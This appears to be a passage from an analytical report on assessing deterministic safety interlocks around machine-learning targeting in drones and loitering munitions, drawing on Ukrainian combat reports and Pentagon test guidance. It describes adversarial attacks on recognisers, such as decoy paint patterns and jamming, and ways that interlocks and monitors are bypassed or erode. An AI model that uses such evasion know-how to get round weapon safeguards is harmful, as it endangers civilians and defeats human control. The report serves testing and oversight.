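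Ukrainian drones navigate under GPS jamming by comparing camera images of roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), which cites the country's defence ministry. But the comparison uses computer vision models, so an area limit that relied on the resulting position would depend on machine learning. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. An assessor can let camera matching block an attack, but should not accept it as the only evidence that the munition is inside its permitted area.

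Whether jamming can cut the pilot's link depends partly on the drone's design. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps both the video feed and the ability to abort. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But cable is scarce, and Yaroslav Azhniuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance software, says in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* that the shortage is pushing units towards autonomous guidance, which also works at longer range. He sells the alternative, but he has a point about range, because the length of the cable limits how far a drone can fly.

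A link can also fail without enemy action. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes break the Starlink satellite connection on the Hornet drone. An operator could therefore lose the ability to abort during the dive, when it matters most.

### How much terminal guidance helps

Ukraine has wide experience with drones that keep flying after their link fails. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot often loses control just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects an object from further away and software follows it for the rest of the flight. The pilot can make corrections while the link lasts.

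CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled test, although people from several organisations agreed on them. The think tank summarises the change as making strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, but the ranges imply a factor of anywhere from 3.5 (20% to 70%) to eight (10% to 80%).

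The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold improvement for its TFL-1 module. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* points out that the developer gives no details of its tests, and Defence Matters notes that no independent test data have been published.

In one military unit's trials, all of the first ten launches hit, according to RBC-Ukraine. A pilot in another brigade said that about half of the first 20 had succeeded in combat. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 69% to 100% for the trials and from 27% to 73% for combat, but they barely overlap. Neither count includes a comparison group flying without the module.

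The baseline is also uncertain. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) puts the effectiveness of ordinary FPV drones at 20–50% and describes the data as fragmentary. If a unit already hit 35% of the time, a rise to 50% would increase its hits by only about two-fifths. A pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

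Still, Ukraine has gone well beyond trials. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance spread widely to FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Together with the interviews, this wide use makes a real benefit likely, even if nobody outside the programmes knows its size.

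None of these figures measures how often the chosen object was a lawful target. In CSIS's account, "success" means coming within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target.

### Finishing an attack and finding a new target

In the guided attacks that CSIS and the TFL-1's makers describe, a person selected the object before the software took over. That is very different from sending a drone to look for something to attack, although people may call both "AI targeting".

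According to DroneXL (2026), Ukraine still has people choose the targets for its deepest strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. People can choose fixed targets before take-off. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* (2026) describes a soldier programming a target into each drone on a laptop before launch. Ifri, a French research institute, found that people in this war have kept control of lethal decisions.

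On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from an AI-controlled drone. Operators had sent the drone to the general area, where it selected a target, most likely some propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift*. The investigators worked from wreckage, which contained a small Nvidia computer and no communication antennas.

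If they are right, the recogniser may have worked as its developers intended, because they had trained it to attack propane tanks. An area limit would have permitted the strike as long as the station was inside the boundary. Without an antenna, nobody could have called the drone off when people came into view.

Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in July that both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat. Accounts differ on whether the Hornet drone selects its own targets. Zhluktenko lists it among drones that continue towards a target an operator has locked, but George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that it can select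 its own target. The 10,000 Hornets are therefore poor evidence for either kind of attack.

An assessor can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the munition has tracked the approved object without a break. Suppose smoke hides the example truck for three seconds. At 15 metres a second, the truck could have moved 45 metres, so whatever the tracker picks up next is a new nomination and needs new consent. A fixed rule can end the attack after a gap of that length, or if the tracked object appears to move faster than a truck can drive. The rule will not detect a tracker that shifts gradually from the truck to a bus beside it.

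### The price of wrong refusals

Interlocks also cost something when nothing is being jammed, because each will sometimes refuse a proper shot. If five interlocks each wrongly refuse 2% of proper shots, and the refusals are independent, the share that remains is

0.98⁵ ≈ 90%.

Independence is close to the worst case here. If all five interlocks always refused the same shots, 98% would remain. Interlocks that fail independently are usually preferred because they protect people better, but they also block more proper attacks.

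Jamming makes the difference between independent and simultaneous refusals much larger. Suppose it causes three of the five interlocks to refuse half of all proper shots. If those refusals are independent, only 12% of proper shots get through. If one cause, such as a missing satellite position, makes all three refuse together, 48% get through. The assessor therefore needs refusal rates measured under jamming, and should ask which interlocks refuse at the same time.

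Whether a 10% loss is acceptable depends on the weapon. At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, terminal guidance raises a drone's success rate from 15% to 75%, and the five interlocks would lower it to about 68%. If guidance only doubled the rate, to 30%, the drone would still succeed 27% of the time with the interlocks. An attacker whose drone misses a truck can also launch another.

A ship may not get another chance to stop an incoming missile. If its defences stop 80% of missiles without interlocks, adding them would raise the share getting through from 20% to about 28%. Keeping 99% of proper shots would require each of the five interlocks to wrongly block only about 0.2% of them. A ship's designers therefore have good reason to use fewer interlocks and to drop any that add little protection against the particular threat.

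### What the munition may do without its link

Designers have four main choices for a munition that loses contact, and they can combine them.

Consent given before the link is lost works well when the munition is already close to its target. A drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses a 300-metre jamming zone in ten seconds. Little is likely to change in that time, though a person could still walk up to the truck. The main risks are an earlier mistake by the operator and the tracker slipping to another object. The operator has to send both the arm and fire messages before the link drops, and an expiry time on them keeps the interval between consent and strike short.

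A pre-approved area lets the munition choose a new target. In the earlier example of a square kilometre with a busy road, the munition encounters about 13 civilian trucks in half an hour. If it may attack whatever the recogniser nominates, and no military truck turns up first, the chance that it attacks a civilian one is about 23%. An operator who rejects nine in ten wrong nominations would reduce that to about 2.6%. Losing the operator therefore increases the risk to civilians far more than losing a few seconds of video. A pre-approved area is easier to justify over open sea, where a commander may know that nothing civilian is present.

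In a reduced mode, the munition loses permission to attack but may still navigate, watch the road, record what it sees and move to a place where the link might return. This suits a loitering munition, which can wait until its power runs low. A reduced mode is almost useless to a ship facing a missile that will arrive in 28 seconds.

An abort is the safest choice for people near the target and the most damaging to the mission. If jamming cuts the link before consent on 30% of flights, and each of those munitions aborts, the other 70% can still seek consent. If the munitions that lose the link enter a reduced mode before aborting, some of them might recover. That sequence is compatible with Directive 3000.09's requirement to stop or ask the operator.

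### Withdrawing permission quickly and restoring it slowly

If a munition can regain a permission it has lost, it needs a rule for when that happens. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed one in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, summing it up as "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

Software that restores permission to fire after one good reading lets an enemy influence when the weapon may fire. Jamming rarely removes every reading, so permission could switch on and off as the signal flickers. Engineers prevent the same behaviour in a thermostat by using different temperatures for switching the heating on and off, a method called hysteresis.

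Requiring several good readings in a row before restoring permission can make false recoveries much rarer. Suppose the munition checks its position data once a second, and under jamming a bad reading passes as good 5% of the time. If one good reading restores permission, the chance of a false recovery within a minute is about 95%. If five in a row are required and the errors are independent, the chance falls to about one in 60,000, but a real recovery takes four seconds longer.

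An enemy can defeat that independence by switching off the jammer for five seconds or by sending a steady false position. Oktenli therefore allows for independent corroboration or fresh operator input as well as persistence. For a munition near civilians, an assessor should insist on fresh input before an attack on any new target. Ukrainian footage suggests this can be quick. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the link drops several times, the screen then shows that the drone is waiting for target confirmation, and about six seconds later the drone has locked on.

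Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. *NavGPT-3* (2026), which describes software for navigating robots, contains a simple way to do this. Each permission has a version number, and the number goes up whenever the system revokes or replaces a permission. The robot carries out a command only if

permission is active, version(command) = current version, and the command's preconditions hold.

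A command still queued when the robot stopped therefore has the wrong number and does nothing. After a protective stop, the robot cannot move until the stop has been cleared, its information is up to date and it has a new permission. In a weapon, that permission should come from the operator, not the learned component.

Immediate withdrawal, if applied carelessly, would also cancel the consent that makes terminal guidance acceptable. Oktenli proposes that a system should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. Consent to attack a particular truck depends on the operator's choice, an unbroken track and a recent time stamp, none of which is immediately affected by losing the link. Permission to attack a different truck requires an operator who can reply, so it should end when the link is lost.

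Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows these rules will jam continuously to create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon with full permission doesn't defeat the jamming and only "converts uncertainty into permission." He would keep the weapon partly useful through a reduced mode, and let some target types remain eligible if several independent onboard sensors agree.

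The reply is right about the quality of the evidence, but jamming can still create a sanctuary. A portable jammer gives little protection if the operator can consent from outside its range. Long-range jamming can cover a much larger area, and trucks inside it may be safe from this munition until the link returns. A strong jammer also reveals its position, and the commander may have other weapons, a fibre-optic drone or a radio relay. If none of these is available, some lawful attacks will not happen. Replacing a person's consent with agreement between sensors is reasonable for a fast missile that two radars can measure. It helps much less with the truck, because two cameras and two recognisers can make the same mistake.

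### Which learned functions survive

Machine learning can still do most of its work in these weapons behind interlocks. Learned software can search video for vehicles, suggest where to look next, estimate position from the ground below, and nominate targets while an operator is available. It can also track a selected object through jamming, the function behind the improvements reported from Ukraine. Tracking is still a hazard, but a short time limit and a rule on broken tracks contain the hazard fairly well.

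Under confinement, a drone cannot choose a new target among mixed traffic when no operator can reply. That ability would be valuable against moving convoys deep inside a jammed area, where no operator could have picked a truck beforehand. No public figure seems to exist for how many more lawful targets a drone hits when it may search for its own, or for how many civilian vehicles it attacks. A programme that wants this function should have to produce both numbers, measured under jamming, before an assessor waives the requirement for operator consent.

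## Testing the interlocks and keeping the approval valid

Evidence that a munition picks the right trucks goes out of date whenever its developers retrain the recogniser, but evidence about its interlocks can stay valid much longer if testers gather it without relying on the recogniser. An assessor should therefore ask for the two kinds of evidence separately.

### Replacing the recogniser with the worst possible commands

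Testers can often check a small interlock completely. One with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, and a bench computer can try them all in seconds. If the order of events matters, ten possible events give 100,000 sequences of five, which is still manageable. Quantities such as distance have too many values to try, so testers need a proof to cover them all.

Testers should then replace the recogniser and tracker with a program that can send any command they could. The program might report a locked target every second while the munition is in its crate, steer at full speed towards the boundary with a tailwind, or flood the interlock with malformed messages while the mission file loads. The interlock passes if none of this arms the warhead or lets the munition attack outside its limits.

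This is a harsher test than flying with the real software. If the real tracker steers at the boundary once in 1,000 flights, there is a 74% chance that it never does so in 300 test flights, and the area limit would then pass without having to act.

Fuzz testing, which sends the interlock random commands, is useful but can miss rare flaws. If a flaw appears only after one particular sequence of ten commands, each chosen from 16, a tester trying 1,000 random sequences a second would take about 35 years on average to find it. An engineer who has read the interlock's logic might find it in an afternoon.

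If testers cannot run the interlock without the recogniser, the interlock probably depends on the recogniser, and every retraining would put the test results in doubt. Testing the interlock alone supports a claim about any recogniser, including one not yet trained. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe claims of this form, in which any behaviour within set bounds is safe. They warn that the assumptions behind such claims are hard to validate and may stop being true. For the area limit, one assumption is that the satellite position is genuine.

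### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection tests what happens when those assumptions fail. Testers stop the clock, cut off a sensor or corrupt the memory, and check that the interlock still blocks. They should also test faults in pairs, which is practical because 20 faults make only 190 pairs. Since a fault's effect can depend on when it occurs, they should inject faults between the arm and fire messages, and confirm that a restart leaves the warhead safe.

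Testers can inject only the faults that somebody has listed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous commands as well as broken parts. Analysts map which parts of the system control which others. For each command, they ask what could go wrong if it is given, omitted, given at the wrong time or out of order, or applied for too long or too short a time. In the example munition, an abort that ends too soon might let the dive resume.

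The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The protection that should have kept the aircraft within safe limits was inadequate, and the manoeuvre for handing control to a person might have been unsafe. STPA results depend heavily on who does the analysis, so another team might have found a different number of issues. Still, the case is a good reason not to treat an earlier approval as proof that the interlocks work.

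### Trials against an opponent who adapts

Bench tests cannot replace trials of the whole weapon. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system and its modules may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

An ordinary test plan samples conditions at intervals and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), this approach tends to make machine learning look more predictable than it is and to miss its worst behaviour. The guidebook suggests adversarial tests in which testers use each result to decide what to try next.

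Suppose one paint pattern in 1,000 makes the recogniser nominate a cheap decoy. Testers who try 100 random patterns have about a 10% chance of finding one that works. An enemy who captures a munition and tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance. An enemy who finds a working pattern can paint it on every decoy and park the decoys beside houses.

The opposing team should be independent of the developers, have time to change tactics between flights, and attack the interlocks and the recogniser at the same time. The munition can carry an inert warhead and a recorder on the fuze, so that testers can count every arming signal.

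### What the Pentagon's documents ask for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets requirements for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests must include attempts to fool the model, tamper with its data and extract information from it. Guidebooks explain how to meet the requirements in Pentagon manuals, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

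The manual also requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Suppose developers train ten versions of the recogniser, each with a true error rate of 2%, and test them on the same 1,000 civilian trucks. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will show an error rate of about 1.3% by luck. If that version were then tested on trucks the developers had never used, its expected error rate would be 2%.

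The manual has two gaps for an assessor. It excludes reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, so its procedures would not cover a tracker trained that way. It also concentrates on the model and on the weapon with the model installed, so the assessor has to ask separately for tests with the recogniser disconnected.

The guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers runtime monitors in more detail. Testers should verify that the monitor detects in real time when the model is unreliable, that the system switches to the backup in time, and that the backup performs adequately. They should also look for harmful interactions between the parts, and check that everything works with the power and cooling available.

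The guidebook warns that a monitor can complicate testing, because testers then have to assess several connected systems. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that a parallel deterministic system reduces the need for detailed evaluation of the AI. Both claims can be true of the example munition. Because of the area limit, the assessor doesn't have to prove that the tracker never steers towards the boundary, but testers still have to show that the combined system can complete an attack.

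The NATO counterparts for arming are STANAG 4187, on the safety design of fuzes, and STANAG 4157, on fuze safety tests. Janow lists both among the standards on which the US Army fuze board bases its reviews.

### Who decides

The Army Fuze Safety Review Board can issue three certificates. The first, for early testing, is optional, but a programme needs an interim certificate before initial production and a final one before fielding. According to Janow, however, the milestone decision authority, the official who approves each stage of the programme, can let it proceed without a certificate. Janow places ultimate responsibility for safety on that official, the programme manager and the project team. The board reviews the design and makes sure that the safety documents properly describe the remaining risk. Passing a milestone does not prove that the board was satisfied, so an assessor should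 ask to see the certificate.

The fuze board does not judge whether a munition attacks the right target. For autonomous weapons, that question belongs in the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes two such reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

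A software setting can change whether a munition counts as autonomous. The example munition is semi-autonomous under the directive if the operator selects every truck, but an update that lets it attack a new truck after losing its radio link makes it autonomous. An assessor should treat that update as a new weapon.

### When developers retrain the model

Suppose the developers retrain the recogniser for a new valley. The fuze board reviews modifications that affect a fuze's safety system or a safety-critical item. If the recogniser cannot influence arming, retraining it affects neither, so the fuze certificate and the results of the tests with arbitrary commands remain valid.

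These results remain valid only if the retraining changed nothing else. A larger network may draw more power, heat the electronics or leave less processor time for the area limit, so testers should repeat the timing and power tests. They should also compare the interlock program's hash with the approved one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file.

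Under the board's rule, a certificate covers one configuration in one application, so a munition can also need a new review when no software has changed. Launching the same munition from an aircraft instead of a tube is a new application, because the fuze would sense a different launch.

After every retraining, testers have to measure again how often the system selects wrong targets, even if its average error rate falls. Suppose the new version errs on 10% of water tankers and 1% of other civilian trucks. If tankers make up 5% of the test set, its average error rate is 1.45%, below the old version's 2%. In a dry valley where half the trucks are tankers, it would err 5.5% of the time. Testers need separate results for each type of truck. They should also measure again how well operators catch mistakes, because the new version's may be harder to spot.

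The directive requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. It also requires tests to show that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly. These aims can conflict. If developers release a version every two weeks and the target tests take six weeks, they will have released three newer versions by the time the results arrive. Units should fly only the latest version that has passed. They should also be able to go back to an earlier one, as the Department of Defense's manual recommends for fielded systems that develop problems.

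Some software keeps learning in use. Valiaveedu recommends comparing each new iteration with the original, but nobody could do that for a munition that learns during a half-hour flight. Its designers should switch learning off before approval.

### How an approval erodes

An approval can also become less reliable even if the software doesn't change. Suppose commanders lengthen the search of the one-square-kilometre area with the busy road from five minutes to 30 in five-minute steps. Each step adds only about 0.03 expected wrong nominations, but together they nearly triple the total. The programme should set a maximum search time that nobody can exceed without a new assessment.

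The same can happen with checks and data. A unit that flies without a current no-strike list in an emergency may do it again because nothing went wrong the first time. The munition's surroundings can also change, for instance when civilians start buying surplus army trucks. The Department of Defense's manual requires a plan for monitoring such changes and criteria that trigger new tests. The department's AI guidebook points out that this requires keeping test teams and equipment after fielding, when programmes would usually cut them back. A programme under pressure to deliver quickly may be tempted to save that money.

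Auditors can look for erosion in the logs. The control station has to keep these logs, because a munition that explodes destroys its own records. If the logs were stored only on the munitions, auditors would learn mostly about the ones that aborted.

| Sign in the logs | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Area or time limits that grow from mission to mission | Commanders treat the last exception as the normal setting |
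| The same waiver, renewed repeatedly | Nobody plans to restore the missing check |
| Map files with new review dates but identical contents | Staff updated the date without looking at the sites |
| Approvals that get faster as nominations increase | Operators have stopped examining the picture |
| A software hash that does not match the approved one | The unit is flying an untested version |
| Frequent resets of a sensor or interlock | Crews have learned to live with a fault |
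| An interlock that stops refusing attacks | Someone has bypassed it, or the missions have changed |

If an interlock stops refusing attacks, auditors should find out why rather than assume that this is good news. An interlock that has been refusing 3% of attempted attacks has only about a 0.2% chance of refusing none of the next 200, assuming that the attempts are independent and nothing has changed.

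### Accepting, restricting or refusing

The assessor can now decide on each claim for the example munition. The test results below are invented, and "restrict" means accepting the claim only under the stated condition.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warhead will not arm in storage or on the launcher | A fuze certificate for this configuration and launcher; no arming under arbitrary commands or injected faults | That engineers thought of every shared cause | Accept |
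| The warhead arms only after the operator's message | Tests of every message order with the recogniser disconnected | That the operator chose the right truck | Accept |
| The munition attacks only within its area and time | A proof of the limit; worst-case steering tests; flights under jamming | That the mission file is right and the satellite position genuine | Restrict: a second person checks the boundary, and the munition aborts if its position is doubtful |
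| It will not attack listed protected places | Tests of the aim point against stored boundaries | That the list is complete | Restrict: fly only where staff have recently checked the list against the ground |
| It will not attack friendly trucks | Tests of the veto with old and missing positions | The location of trucks and soldiers that do not report | Restrict: keep it away from areas where friendly forces may be |
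| The operator catches wrong nominations | Operators approved 10 of 100 planted errors | Their performance under fire and with a retrained recogniser | Restrict: use only the tested version, display and workload |
| The tracker stays on the approved truck | Flights with other vehicles alongside; an abort after a broken track | Gradual shifts to another vehicle, and errors too late to abort | Restrict: no attacks in traffic, and a short limit between consent and impact |
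| It can safely choose a new truck after losing its link | A 2% error rate on civilian trucks at one test site | The error rate elsewhere, and whether any particular truck is a lawful target | Refuse |
| The approval survives retraining | Matching hashes for the interlocks; repeated timing and power tests | The new error rate on civilian trucks | Accept for arming; refuse for target choice until testers repeat the target trials |
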